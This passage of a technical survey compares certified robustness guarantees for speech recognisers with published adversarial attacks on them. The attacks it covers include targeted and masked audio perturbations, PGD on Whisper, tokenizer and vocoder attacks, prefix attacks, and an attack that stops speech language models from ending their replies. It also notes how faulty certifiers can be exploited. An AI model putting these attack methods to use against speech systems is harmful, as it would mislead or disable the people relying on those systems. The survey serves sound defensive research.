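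The published settings also weaken the confidence statement. The procedure compares the clip with every centroid, and each comparison can fail with probability α. Korzh and colleagues give the overall error probability as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1) for K speakers, which is 67% with their defaults of α = 0.001 and K = 1,118. The true rate is probably much lower, because the inequality behind each comparison is conservative, but a certificate needs a small bound. Setting α to one in a million would reduce the bound to 0.1%, and the certified accuracies hardly depend on α.

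The dialogue agent listens and speaks at the same time. Its encoder produces a vector of 512 numbers 12.5 times per second, and Shamsaie and Modarressi add noise to these vectors. A separate language model classifies each reply, for example as a refusal or an answer. The certificate covers only this classification, so the agent's wording may change within the certified radius. With 1,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.616.

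Extending the guarantee from the representation to the audio requires a Lipschitz constant for the encoder. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimate local constants on 10,000 recordings and use the 95th percentile, 3.7. About 5% of those recordings exceed it, so the guarantee does not extend to the audio. Shamsaie and Modarressi call the resulting audio radius heuristic. It corresponds to perturbations about 26 dB below the threshold at which the speech masks them. The attacks they tested were louder, ranging from 20 dB below that threshold to the threshold itself.

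Shamsaie and Modarressi shape the noise in that certificate according to the region containing the clean vector, then hold the shape fixed. A deployed system that receives an altered recording doesn't have the clean vector, so it might use a different shape, in which case the theorem no longer applies. Using one shape for all inputs, which they also allow, avoids this problem. The version they propose to deploy uses no smoothing at run time and has no certificate.

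### One radius, different guarantees

Even among waveform certificates, the same radius can correspond to different guarantees. Park and colleagues smoothed two classifiers with σ = 0.0025, one for keywords and one for environmental sounds. Both had a median certified radius of 0.007996, which corresponds to an SNR of 84 dB for keywords and 91 dB for environmental sounds.

Both parts of this result follow from the set-up. The radius 0.007996, or 3.20σ, is the largest that can be proved with 10,000 copies at this noise level, so it shows only that all the copies agreed for at least half of the clips in each data set. Park and colleagues also scale every clip to the same root-mean-square amplitude. A five-second environmental clip therefore has √5 times the ℓ2 norm of a one-second keyword clip, which accounts for the whole 7 dB difference.

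The median stayed at this limit at every noise level. As σ rose from 0.0025 to 0.02, the median radius for keywords grew eightfold, while the share of clips with a correct answer and a positive radius fell only from 92.25% to 92.10%. The keyword classifier could probably support larger radii than the 0.064 in the table with more noise or more copies.

Adding noise to the log-mel features instead of the waveform certifies robustness to changes in the features. For environmental sounds at σ = 0.02, it gave a positive radius to 68.4% of the clips, compared with 65.5% for noise on the waveform, but the higher figure doesn't mean that the system is more robust to added sound. If the features are plain natural logarithms of power, a perturbation with 3.2% of the amplitude in one band of one frame can use up a radius of 0.064, and in a nearly silent band that is a very faint sound.

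A certificate on a recogniser's internal representation also covers a waveform perturbation only if a separate bound shows that the perturbation moves the representation by no more than the certified radius. For a linear projection, the ∞→2 norm can provide this bound.

If a program adds noise to the waveform and then clips every sample to the range from −1 to 1 before classifying it, the smoothing theorem still holds for the same ball of waveform perturbations. However, the certificate then applies to the classifier together with the clipping step, rather than to the classifier alone. With σ = 0.0025, clipping reduced the share of keyword recordings with a positive radius from 92.3% to 80.1%, and the share of environmental recordings from 68.7% to 53.7%.

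For keywords, Park and colleagues found that clipping made the effective perturbation 272 times as large as the added noise. Most of that change was to the speech itself. Their SNR figures imply that the clips had a root-mean-square amplitude of 1, so a limit of ±1 cuts off the louder parts of even a clean clip. At that scale, a factor of 272 means that clipping changed the signal by about two thirds of its ℓ2 norm.

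Scaling the noisy clip by its peak gave a factor of 351, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, because that formula restores the peak of the clean clip and should change very little. That factor would fit a program that scales every clip to a peak of 1. Whatever the explanation, a deployed system that clips or rescales its input needs a certificate that includes the same step, and that certificate doesn't cover a system without the step. Park and colleagues recommend that every audio certificate specify where the noise enters, how the program sets the volume, and what happens to the signal after the noise.

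### Whole transcripts

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, smooth a recogniser by transcribing many noisy copies of the audio, aligning the transcripts and voting on the words. They explain that returning the most frequent transcript fails because 100 noisy copies of a sentence can produce 100 different transcripts. Each then has a share of 1%, but the radius formula requires one transcript to be clearly more frequent than the rest. Voting on the words is a sensible defence, but the smoothing theorem doesn't directly cover it, because a change in one transcript can alter the alignment of all the others.

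Olivier and Raj prove a guarantee on the word error rate, but they consider it infeasible to compute and report no certified radii. Later papers describe this work differently. Korzh and colleagues accurately write that smoothing can "theoretically" certify speech recognition, while Shamsaie and Modarressi describe the transcripts as certified.

A more modest guarantee is easy to compute. Pick any property that a transcript either has or lacks, such as containing the word "not" or having a word error rate of at most 20% against the transcript of the clean recording. If a share p of the noisy transcripts has the property, the worst-case argument above shows that after any perturbation of ℓ2 norm ρ the share is still at least

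$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right).$$

For example, if "not" appears in 95% of the noisy transcripts, it still appears in at least 74% of them after any perturbation with ρ = σ, and in a majority up to ρ = 1.64σ. In practice, p has to be a lower confidence bound, as before. The number of possible transcripts no longer matters, because each one either contains "not" or doesn't.

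These guarantees do not certify a whole transcript. They show that certain words remain in most of the noisy transcripts, but not that the words are in the right order or that no extra words appear. Each of those conditions needs its own guarantee, based on the share of noisy transcripts that meet it, and all the guarantees hold together only within the smallest of their radii. Even without an attack, a smoothed transcript has more errors than an ordinary one because the recogniser works from noisy audio.

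*What Was That Again?* (Cullen, Marchant and colleagues, 2026) presents a recogniser based on a similar idea. A statistical test accumulates evidence that a word belongs in the transcript and that adversarial alternatives do not, then a ranking procedure selects the final sequence. This method reduced word error rate by up to 55% (relative) across four recognisers.

The subtitle claims certified robustness, but the abstract calls the mechanism "certification-inspired" and gives no norm, perturbation budget or radius. Going by that description, the method uses the statistics of certification but does not prove that the words stay the same under perturbations up to a stated size. If a word recurs across repeated transcriptions, that is evidence about the recording the system received, which an attacker may already have altered. To give a robustness guarantee, the word's share would have to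 be measured under noise of a known distribution, so that the inequality above could convert it into a radius.

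## What attacks achieve against speech recognisers

Attacks work on whole transcripts, unlike the certificates computed for speech so far. In 2018, an attack could make a recogniser output any chosen sentence. By 2026, perturbations computed on public models had raised the word error rates of three commercial recognisers to between 20% and 50% in one English test, although the attackers couldn't inspect those systems. Each result is a lower bound on the worst-case damage within the attack's budget.

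### The search for a perturbation

Let y be the correct transcript of the recording x, and let ℓ(x, y) be the negative logarithm of the probability that the recogniser assigns to y. Training makes this number small. An untargeted attack with an ℓ∞ budget tries to make it large again:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y).$$

A targeted attack minimises ℓ(x + δ, t) over the same perturbations, where t is the sentence the attacker chose. Attacks optimise ℓ instead of the word error rate because the error rate changes only when a word in the transcript changes, so it provides no useful gradient.

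Computing the gradient of ℓ requires the model's weights. An attacker who lacks them can compute δ on a public model, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the target.

Carlini and Wagner choose a target sentence and search for the quietest perturbation that makes the recogniser output it, lowering the cap on the perturbation's size until the search fails. Their results therefore give the size the attack needed, while most later papers fix ε and measure the errors.

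### From DeepSpeech to Whisper

Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a recurrent network with a CTC output. They chose ten random wrong sentences as targets for each of 100 Common Voice recordings, and the attack succeeded for every target. The peak of the perturbation was on average 31 dB below the peak of the recording, and 95% of the values lay between 15 and 45 dB below. When the recogniser took the most likely label in each frame, the average was 38 dB below. A perturbation more than 45 dB below was enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing, while making it transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence took a louder perturbation, at 20 dB below.

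Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were fragile. Adding random noise removed the attacker's sentence from the transcript, even when the noise was too weak to change the transcript of an ordinary recording. Playing the sound through a loudspeaker also removed it. The attack could survive noise if the perturbation was made about 10 dB louder, and MP3 compression if it was made about 15 dB louder. Carlini and Wagner also found that one step along the gradient, which is often enough to fool an image classifier, did not produce a chosen sentence. The recogniser is too nonlinear for the gradient at the clean recording to show which perturbation would produce that sentence.

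A year later, *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) presented an attack whose perturbations are much harder to hear. A loud sound masks quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, so an attacker can hide more energy there. The attack starts from a small perturbation under an ℓ∞ cap, then drops the cap and penalises only energy above the masking threshold. It made Lingvo, an attention-based recogniser, transcribe all 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings as exactly the attacker's sentence, although Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings perfectly.

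Because the final perturbation has no cap, the evidence that it is quiet comes from a listening test. Listeners reported noise in 23% of the attacked recordings, compared with 19% of the clean ones and 66% of those made with the 2018 attack. When they compared an attacked recording with the original, they judged the original more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Olivier and Raj published the first attacks on Whisper in *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022). Whisper performs well on noisy and unfamiliar recordings, but their attacks succeeded on a large majority of inputs for models of every size, both with and without a target sentence. Whisper was no more robust to untargeted attacks than older recognisers. Making the multilingual models detect the wrong language was an easy way to spoil their transcripts.

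In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) measured how the damage grows with the perturbation budget. They scaled 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings to a peak amplitude of 1 and ran 100 steps of untargeted PGD. When the change to each audio sample was capped at 0.0001, the word error rate of Whisper's base model rose from 5.3% to 6.8%. It reached 38% at a cap of 0.001, 77% at 0.005 and 96% at 0.02. Random noise capped at 0.02 gave only 6.1%, so almost all the damage comes from the direction of the perturbation.

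The same attack at 0.02 raised the error rate of wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser with a CTC output, to only 34%. That model may be more robust, or PGD may be worse at attacking it. Error rates also vary a lot between clips. For Whisper at 0.001, the 95% confidence interval is 5 points either way. With 1,000 clips, the interval couldn't be that wide if every clip's error rate were below 100%, so Whisper must have written many more wrong words than the speaker said on some clips.

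### Attacking the representation

An attack can also ignore the transcript and push the representation away from its clean value, as in the worst case D(ε) defined at the start of the report. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack on speech tokenizers, the front ends that turn sound into vectors or discrete codes for a language model. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed representations, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It does this in several encoders at once, including those of Whisper and HuBERT, a model that learns from unlabelled speech. No sample may change by more than 8/255, or 0.031, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a penalty favours perturbations that the speech masks.

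The attack raised the average word error rate of nine recognisers on LibriTTS, a set of read English, from 2.5% to 61%. Gaussian noise with slightly more energy than the attack raised it to 3.4%. The attack had used the encoders of two of the nine, HuBERT and Whisper, whose error rates reached 157% and 111%. The other seven had error rates from 20% to 64%, and their average of 41% is a better measure of what an attacker can do to an unknown system. The attack also transferred to Mandarin speech, with an average error rate of 51%.

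The perturbation is easy to hear. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 16 dB, and 20 listeners rated the audio quality 3.0 out of 5 on average. Zhang and colleagues compare the noise to that in a café or on a street and aim only to keep the recording usable.

Attacks shift the representations of some models much more than others. In HuBERT, the cosine similarity between clean and attacked speech fell from 0.88 at the input embedding to 0.08 at the last layer, where the vectors were almost perpendicular. In Whisper, it was still 0.85 at the last layer, yet attacks ruined the transcripts of both models. Cosine similarity alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Vectors from some encoders share a large common component, which keeps the similarity high even between unrelated sounds, and a decoder may depend on small differences in the rest.

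Zhang and colleagues also followed the perturbation through S3Tokenizer, which outputs discrete codes. They divided the ℓ2 norm of the change by the ℓ2 norm of the clean signal at each stage:

- In the waveform, the ratio was 0.154.
- In the mel spectrogram, it was 0.771, five times as large.
- At the encoder's output, it was 1.520, nearly ten times as large as in the waveform.

In the end, 99.7% of the codes changed. Most of the amplification happens before the neural network, which is consistent with logarithmic features being sensitive in quiet bands. The encoder adds only another factor of two, but this probably understates its sensitivity. Two unrelated vectors of equal length differ by about 1.41 times that length, so a ratio of 1.52 leaves little room for growth. The encoder could amplify a smaller perturbation more.

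Much of the attack's strength comes from a single direction. Zhang and colleagues compared the encoders' gradients and extracted the direction they had most in common. On 30 recordings, a perturbation along that direction alone gave HuBERT a word error rate of 155%. The full attack gave 192%, and what remained of it after removing the shared direction gave 26%. Because HuBERT's own gradient helped to define the direction, this test doesn't show how well the direction works on an unseen model.

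The damage also depends on exact timing. HuBERT's error rate was only 14% when the full perturbation was shifted in time, but 59% when it was correctly aligned, even at half amplitude.

### Speech language models that don't stop

Speech language models answer a spoken question with speech or text, and they stop when they produce an end marker. *Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that delays this marker so that the model wastes computing time. The attack changes each sample by at most 0.0001, and only in the parts of the recording that contain speech.

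The attack counted as successful when the response reached the experiment's limit of 1,024 tokens. It succeeded on 87% of recordings with LFM2.5-Audio, 84% with Fun-Audio-Chat and 83% with Qwen2-Audio. The attack lengthened LFM2.5-Audio's average response from 198 to 942 tokens, while random noise hardly changed the length. It is unknown how long the responses would have become without the limit. The content of the responses stayed mostly intact, and the extra length was largely silence.

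In the test by Prescott and colleagues, the same cap of 0.0001 raised Whisper's error rate by only 1.5 points. The two results come from different models and searches of different lengths, but they suggest that a cap small enough to protect one property of the output can leave another badly exposed. An attack can change when a response ends by altering one recurring decision, but it has to change many words to spoil a transcript.

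The attack needs access to the model's weights. Perturbations made for one of the three models worked on another in only 7% to 13% of cases, and MP3 compression weakened them.

### Budgets in one unit

The table converts the waveform budgets to amplitudes for a recording assumed to peak at 1, on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1. A budget of d decibels relative to the peak becomes 10^(d/20), so −31 dB becomes 0.028. Multiplying an amplitude by 32,768 gives its size in integer steps of a 16-bit recording.

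| Attack | Model | Stated size | Amplitude | 16-bit steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | DeepSpeech | −31 dB on average | 0.028 | 924 | chosen sentence in 100% of cases |
| Carlini and Wagner | DeepSpeech, simplest decoding | −38 dB on average | 0.013 | 413 | chosen sentence |
| Prescott and colleagues, PGD | Whisper base | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 3.3 | WER 6.8% |
| Prescott and colleagues, PGD | Whisper base | 0.001 | 0.001 | 33 | WER 38% |
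| Prescott and colleagues, PGD | Whisper base | 0.02 | 0.02 | 655 | WER 96% |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, PGD | Whisper small | 0.02 | 0.02 | 655 | WER 61% |
| Zhang and colleagues | seven unseen recognisers | 8/255 | 0.031 | 1,028 | WER 20% to 64% |
| Cheng and colleagues | three speech language models | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 3.3 | length limit reached in 83% to 87% of cases |

The rows diverge for quieter recordings. Carlini and Wagner measure the perturbation relative to the recording's peak, so its amplitude shrinks as the peak does, while Zhang and colleagues use a fixed cap. If the speech peaks at 0.3, a cap of 0.031 is only 20 dB below the peak, instead of the 30 dB for speech that peaks at 1.

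The search method matters as well as the budget. The PGD result of 61% comes from a comparison in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the June 2026 paper that introduced the vocoder attack. Adding momentum to PGD, with the same cap and number of steps, raised the same model's error rate to 78%, so the result without momentum understated the possible damage by at least 17 percentage points.

### Attacks outside a norm ball

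A perturbation budget defines a norm ball around the recording. Several strong attacks produce audio outside this ball because they don't keep each sample close to its original value.

The vocoder attack changes the speech features E(x) and rebuilds the sound with the vocoder V:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=V\bigl(E(x)+\delta\bigr),\qquad \|\delta\|_F\le0.1\,\|E(x)\|_F .$$

The budget limits the change in the features to 10% of their overall norm. It does not limit the difference between the two waveforms, which can be large even when they sound alike, because a vocoder need not reproduce the timing of each wave exactly.

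The vocoder attack was optimised on the small Whisper model and raised its word error rate from 4.8% to 75%. On four versions of Whisper with adversarial training, which trains a recogniser on attacked recordings, ordinary PGD produced error rates of only 8% to 10%, while the vocoder attack produced 67% to 71%. The attack also transferred to other models, with error rates of 53% on the large Whisper model and about 40% on two recognisers with CTC outputs. When the search ran without the objective of causing errors, the rebuilt speech had an error rate of 6.6%, so the vocoder alone did not cause the high error rates.

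Ten listeners judged 86% of the pairs of clean and attacked recordings to be indistinguishable. People who transcribed the attacked recordings made errors on only 5.5% of the words.

An attack can also fall outside an ordinary perturbation budget by adding sound before the speech starts, which makes the input longer. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* includes a known attack of this type in its comparison. The attack puts the same 0.64-second segment in front of every recording. The segment's amplitude is at most 0.02 and the speech is unchanged, yet Whisper's error rate reached 99.5%. Adversarial training stopped the attack almost completely, reducing the error rate to about 6%.

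Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, built AudioShield, a resynthesis attack to protect callers from automatic surveillance. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses speech and rebuilds it, and adds one fixed perturbation to the compressed version. Because the perturbation is fixed, AudioShield can process calls in real time. By the team's measure, it protected more than 75% of recordings against commercial and open recognisers.

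Zhang and colleagues got weaker results when they tested AudioShield, with average error rates of 14% on LibriTTS and 53% on a second English set. The difference between its output and the original had more energy than the original, with an SNR of about −2.4 dB. This SNR is a poor measure of audible noise in rebuilt speech, but the listeners also rated the voice only 1.7 out of 5 for similarity to the original speaker.

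Playing an attack through a loudspeaker also takes it outside the ball, because the room adds echoes to the speech and the perturbation. The masked attack of Qin and colleagues never succeeded in simulated rooms. When they optimised over many random rooms and allowed louder perturbations, 63% to 65% of the attacks produced the exact sentence, but listeners heard noise in all of those recordings. Combining this method with masking lowered the success rate to 50%, and listeners still heard noise in 83% of the recordings.

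The vocoder attack did better in real rooms. In a test of 100 sentences from three speakers, played through a loudspeaker and recorded on smartphones, the error rate was 78%, compared with 7.5% for clean speech played the same way. Jin and colleagues report 69% protection over the air.

### Defences tested by attack

Most defences for speech recognisers come without a proof of robustness, so researchers test them with attacks. The result depends on whether the attacker knows about the defence and optimises the attack against it. Testing with an attacker who doesn't know about the defence can make it look much stronger than it is.

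Zhang and colleagues, for example, passed their attacked recordings through several filters. The best one, AudioPure, adds noise and then removes it with a generative model, which lowered one recogniser's error rate from 104% to 22%. They also trained a more robust tokenizer, partly on recordings made with their own attack. A language model that used it scored 78 on understanding attacked spoken commands, compared with 35 for the best existing tokenizer. They did not adapt the attack to either defence, so both results probably overstate the protection.

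Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, tested an informed attacker against a defence that randomly switches the recogniser's computation between one 32-bit and two 16-bit number formats. Ordinary transcripts hardly change for most models, but a finely tuned perturbation often stops working when the rounding changes.

Choosing the format at random reduced the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack from nearly 100% to between 34% and 73%, depending on the model, when attackers had optimised for a single format. The rate cannot fall much below a third, because the random choice matches the attacker's format one time in three. Pizarro and colleagues count the defence as successful whenever the transcript differs from the attacker's sentence, even if the transcript is still wrong.

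An attacker who optimised for all three formats at once succeeded every time. On three German models, this took a perturbation only 1 to 2.4 dB louder, measured by the average SNR of short frames. Pizarro and colleagues had also used disagreement between the formats to detect attacks. On the German models, their detector gave an attacked recording a higher score than a clean one in 86% to 94% of random pairs. Against the attacker who optimised for all three formats, that share fell to 47% or 48%, no better than guessing.

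Combining the formats with a second detector, which measures how uncertain the recogniser is about each token, made the attack much noisier. The SNR fell to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, meaning the perturbation had 44% to 113% of the speech's energy. The attack still succeeded and evaded the detector, but a person would notice the noise. Those attacks ran for 1,000 steps, and a better search might find quieter ones.

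Prescott and colleagues studied neural audio codecs, which compress speech by replacing its internal vectors with the nearest entries in a series of learned tables. Small changes to the sound may leave the chosen entries the same, so the codec can remove a perturbation before the recogniser receives it. When perturbations were capped at 0.001 and the attacker ignored the codec, three neural codecs lowered Whisper's error rate from 38% to between 9% and 11%, while the conventional formats MP3 and Opus lowered it to about 19%.

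Attacking through a codec is difficult because choosing the nearest entry has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A common workaround computes the gradient as if the codec left the sound unchanged. With this method and a cap of 0.005, five times as large as before, the error rate was only 7%, lower than the 9% to 11% that an attacker achieved with the smaller cap and no knowledge of the codec. Every perturbation within the smaller cap is also allowed under the larger one, so the worst-case error rate must be at least as high under the larger cap. The 7% is therefore not evidence of strong protection, because the search failed to find perturbations as effective as those already known.

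Prescott and colleagues then used a smooth approximation of the table lookup during the search and tested the attack on the real codec. This attack caused much more damage, especially when the codec used few or a moderate number of tables. A moderate number had seemed best for several codecs against the uninformed attacker, but most of that advantage disappeared. They used the same settings for every codec without tuning them, so a stronger attack may well exist.

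## Where the gap between certificates and attacks comes from

Some published attacks on speech models use perturbations hundreds of times larger than those published certificates cover. This gap may reflect a loose proof or a fragile model, but it may also come from comparing different models, norms, recording lengths and volumes. Separating these causes requires putting a certificate and an attack on the same scale.

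### A two-second command

A two-second spoken command sampled at 48,000 samples per second has 96,000 samples, or 80 frames of 1,200. A perturbation that changes every sample by ε has an ℓ2 norm of ε√96,000, or about 310ε. If a certificate guarantees a classifier's answer against every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R, it therefore covers changes of up to about R/310 per sample. The same limit applies to DCT coefficients. If the classifier receives only a rank-200 projection of each frame, with a certified ℓ∞-to-ℓ2 norm of 22.9, the norm for the whole command is 22.9 × √80 ≈ 205, and the limit on each DCT coefficient rises to R/205.

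Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the AudioPure defence in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. They certified 40% of one-second clips of spoken digits at a radius of R = 0.25, with 16,000 samples per second. At 48,000 samples per second, the same sound has three times as many samples and √3 times the ℓ2 norm, so the radius becomes 0.433 if an ideal filter resamples the command before classification. The table relies on the untested assumption that a classifier of two-second commands would also reach this radius, with or without the projection. It compares the resulting caps with the cap of 8/255, or 0.031, in the tokenizer attack by Zhang and colleagues.

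| What the attacker may change | Certified cap | Attack's cap divided by certified cap |
|---|---|---|
| Every DCT coefficient, with the projection | 0.0021 | 15, but in different bases |
| Every DCT coefficient, without the projection | 0.0014 | 22, but in different bases |
| Every waveform sample | 0.0014 | 22 |

Only the last row is directly comparable with the attack, which limits how much each waveform sample can change. The first row's better-looking result is not comparable, because a perturbation of 0.031 on every sample can change a single DCT coefficient by up to 1.09, about 500 times the certified limit.

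The models also differ. The attack spoiled whole transcripts, while the certificate covers a choice among ten digits. An attack on one model can even be smaller than the certificate for another. Prescott and colleagues raised Whisper's word error rate to 38% with a cap of 0.001, which is below the certified 0.0014. These results don't conflict, because a valid certificate rules out attacks within its bound only for the same model, norm and definition of failure.

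The choice of certificate matters even more. The median radius of 0.064 that Park and colleagues certified for keywords applies to clips with a root-mean-square amplitude of 1. For speech with an amplitude of 0.1, the radius shrinks to 0.0064, and the ratio in the last row grows from 22 to about 880. But 0.064 was the largest radius they could prove with their noise level and number of copies, so much of this increase may come from the experiment's settings.

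### Accounting for the factor of 22

Wu and colleagues also used PGD to attack an undefended digit classifier, and a cap of 0.002 on each sample left only 1% of its answers correct. The cap of 0.031 is 15.7 times as large, so most of the factor of 22 comes from using a cap far larger than needed to break an undefended digit classifier. Doubling the length of the recording contributes another factor of √2. The remaining 1% comes from the difference between 0.002 and 0.25/√16,000 ≈ 0.00198, the certified cap for a one-second clip.

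None of this factor comes from the semidefinite relaxation, because without a projection the norm is exactly √n. The next table lists what else contributes to the gap in other comparisons.

| Contribution | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation of the norm | none without a projection, at most 1.25 with one | proved |
| Projection and basis | a gain of about 1.5 for DCT caps, almost none for waveform caps | certified on speech in the DCT basis, derived for the waveform |
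| Length of the recording | 1.4 for two seconds and 3.2 for ten, relative to one second | proved for a fixed ℓ2 radius |
| Using a ball instead of a cube | 0 to 6 percentage points of accuracy | measured with PGD on defended digit classifiers |
| Composition of layers | none with smoothing, a factor of thousands when multiplying norms | measured on a small image network, unknown for speech encoders |
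| Output rule | no reliable estimate | unknown |
| Attacks outside the norm ball | no finite factor | demonstrated by attacks |

The factor of 1.25 applies to the optimum of the relaxation, but Awasthi and colleagues ran their algorithm with a slack of ¼ when they searched for projections. If the loop ended by meeting its stopping rule, the certified norm could be up to 12% above the optimum. The total overestimate could then reach 40%, or 2.9 dB, which is still small compared with the other factors.

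The fourth row concerns the ball that an ℓ2 certificate covers, which includes perturbations that a cap on every sample forbids. Wu and colleagues tested attacks under both constraints. Their ℓ2 budget of 0.253 equals 0.002 × √16,000, so the ball just encloses the cube of perturbations allowed by a cap of 0.002 on each of 16,000 samples. After 100 steps of PGD, AudioPure's accuracy was 84% under either constraint. A classifier with adversarial training scored 71% under the cap and 65% in the ball, perhaps because it had trained only on capped attacks. Allowing the whole ball therefore reduces accuracy only a little here, unless PGD missed much worse perturbations inside it.

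Some of the loss from longer recordings is avoidable. If a decision depends on only one second of sound, the certificate can ignore perturbations outside that second. This doesn't work for a recogniser that applies attention to the whole recording.

Multiplying the layers' bounds gave a factor of 1.5 million for the idealised 12-block encoder described earlier. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimated how much a real convolutional speech encoder amplifies small changes and found a median factor of 2.4. The two numbers describe different encoders, and the second is not an upper bound, so their ratio doesn't measure how loose the first bound is. Measuring that would require both figures for the same encoder.

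The output rule affects the attack as well as the certificate. Carlini and Wagner needed a peak of about 0.028 to produce an exact sentence, while Prescott and colleagues caused many errors with 0.001. Part of this difference comes from the models and search methods, but an attacker who accepts any error also has an easier task. A certificate against any change of text has to rule out these easier attacks too.

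Rescaling does not make the vocoder and prefix attacks comparable with the certificates. An ℓ∞ certificate on the waveform can be perfectly tight and still not cover these attacks.

### Telling a loose certificate from a fragile model

The best way to measure the gap is to run a strong attack and a certificate on the same model, recording, norm and perturbation budget. At most one can succeed, because a successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that recording, while a valid certificate proves that no such attack exists. If both fail, we don't know whether the model is robust there, and the share of recordings where this happens measures the combined weakness of the attack and the certificate.

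If the certificate and the attack both succeed, the certifier is wrong. Tobler and colleagues exposed faulty certification software this way. They also point out that an adversary who chooses a model's initial weights can exploit the fault to make the software certify fragile inputs, even after the user has trained the model for robustness. Running the attack is therefore useful even when the input has a certificate.

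The table gives results for handwritten and spoken digits. The image results come from Raghunathan and colleagues, who allowed a change of 0.1 per pixel.

| Model and certificate | Correct under attack | Certified | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer image network, semidefinite | 91% | 82% | 9% |
| Same network, linear programming | 91% | 0% | 91% |
| Image network trained with a gradient certificate, joint semidefinite | 85% | 80% | 5% |
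| Smoothed AudioPure on speech, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | at most 45% | 40% | at most 5% |

The last row comes from Wu and colleagues, whose headline figures of 84% correct under attack and 40% certified describe two different systems. The gap between these figures therefore doesn't show that the certificate is very loose. The attacked system adds a little noise and removes it in three steps, while the certified one adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and removes it in a single step. With this much noise, accuracy is only about 45% before any attack, compared with 97% for the first system.

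The certified system's worst-case accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy on clean clips, which is about 45%. At a radius of 0.25, the certified accuracy is 40%, so the certificate is nearly tight for this system. Both accuracies are low mainly because of the heavy noise. At a radius of 1.0, the certified accuracy is 21%, which leaves a much wider range for the worst-case accuracy, so an attack on the smoothed system would be informative.

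Less noise might give a better result at the smaller radius. With 100,000 copies and the usual 99.9% confidence, smoothing can prove a radius of up to 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise, so a standard deviation of 0.066 would be enough in principle. Wu and colleagues tested only 0.5 and 1.0. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.07, the noise would then be about as strong as the speech, instead of seven times as strong as it is at 0.5.

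Comparing several certificates on one network can also expose looseness without an attack. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares three relaxations on a small network with one hidden layer, all with a budget of 0.1. Linear programming certified 12% of inputs, second-order cone programming 52%, and semidefinite programming 86%. Second-order cone programming is between the other two in both precision and computation. At least 74% of inputs were therefore robust but not certified by linear programming, because its relaxation was too loose. On a network with two hidden layers, linear programming certified no inputs at a budget of 0.04, while second-order cone programming certified 60% at the larger budget of 0.10.

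The semidefinite program was more precise than the cone program but much slower, taking 329 minutes per image compared with 19 seconds. The fastest combination of methods in that paper certified the same 86% in 45 minutes.

Ryou and colleagues offer similar evidence for LSTM networks, where their simpler bounds made deeper networks look more fragile. On handwritten digits cut into four strips, these bounds certified 89% of images with one LSTM layer, 73% with two and 65% with three. Optimising the bounds for each image raised the shares to 91%, 92% and 95%.

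A time limit can also lower the certified share. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) counts an image as a failure if verification takes more than 120 seconds. A low score in such a test may reflect a fragile network, a loose bound or a slow computer.

For spoken dialogue, Shamsaie and Modarressi come close to a paired test, but they attacked the deployed agent and certified a smoothed version. Their heuristic conversion puts the certified radius 26 dB below the masking threshold, and two choices account for up to 8 dB of that gap. Using 218,000 noisy copies instead of 1,000 could add 4.2 dB to the radius if all copies agreed, and using the encoder's median amplification instead of the 95th percentile would add 3.8 dB. The radius would then be about 18 dB below the threshold, within the range of the attacks. The conversion would be even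 less cautious, but an attack on the smoothed agent at that level would show whether the estimate is plausible.

### Remedies and their costs

Training can make a network easier to certify. Awasthi and colleagues suggested using the ∞→2 norm in training but did not try it. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues for training with Lipschitz bounds, on the grounds that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification do not conflict in principle. Under mild assumptions about the data, some function with a bounded Lipschitz constant is both perfectly accurate and robust.

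If any two inputs with different correct answers are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be certified within a radius of r on every input by scoring each class by the negative distance to its nearest member. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the correct score leads by at least 2r, so a perturbation smaller than r can't change the answer. Computing these scores would require knowing every possible input in advance, so the construction doesn't show that a network can learn such a function from examples. In speech, the separation may also be small. "Can" and "can't" may differ only in a faint final consonant, and no training can certify both recordings at a radius larger than half the distance between them. Existing recognisers would also need retraining, which would probably reduce their accuracy.

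A low-rank projection takes less computation, but it helps by a factor of only about 1.5, and only if a cap on DCT coefficients describes the attacker well. Awasthi and colleagues support that assumption with an experiment on photographs. They put random perturbations into a few DCT coefficients while changing no pixel by more than 0.09. The changes were plainly visible when concentrated in one coefficient and harder to see when spread over more. The experiment suggests that an invisible change to a photograph should be small in the DCT basis.

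For sound, masking complicates this argument. An attacker who exploits it can make larger changes exactly where the speech is strong, and a projection fitted to speech keeps those frequencies. The relaxation can accommodate such an attacker. If coefficient i has its own cap c_i, any dual certificate y still gives a valid bound:

$$\|A\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2\,y_i}.$$

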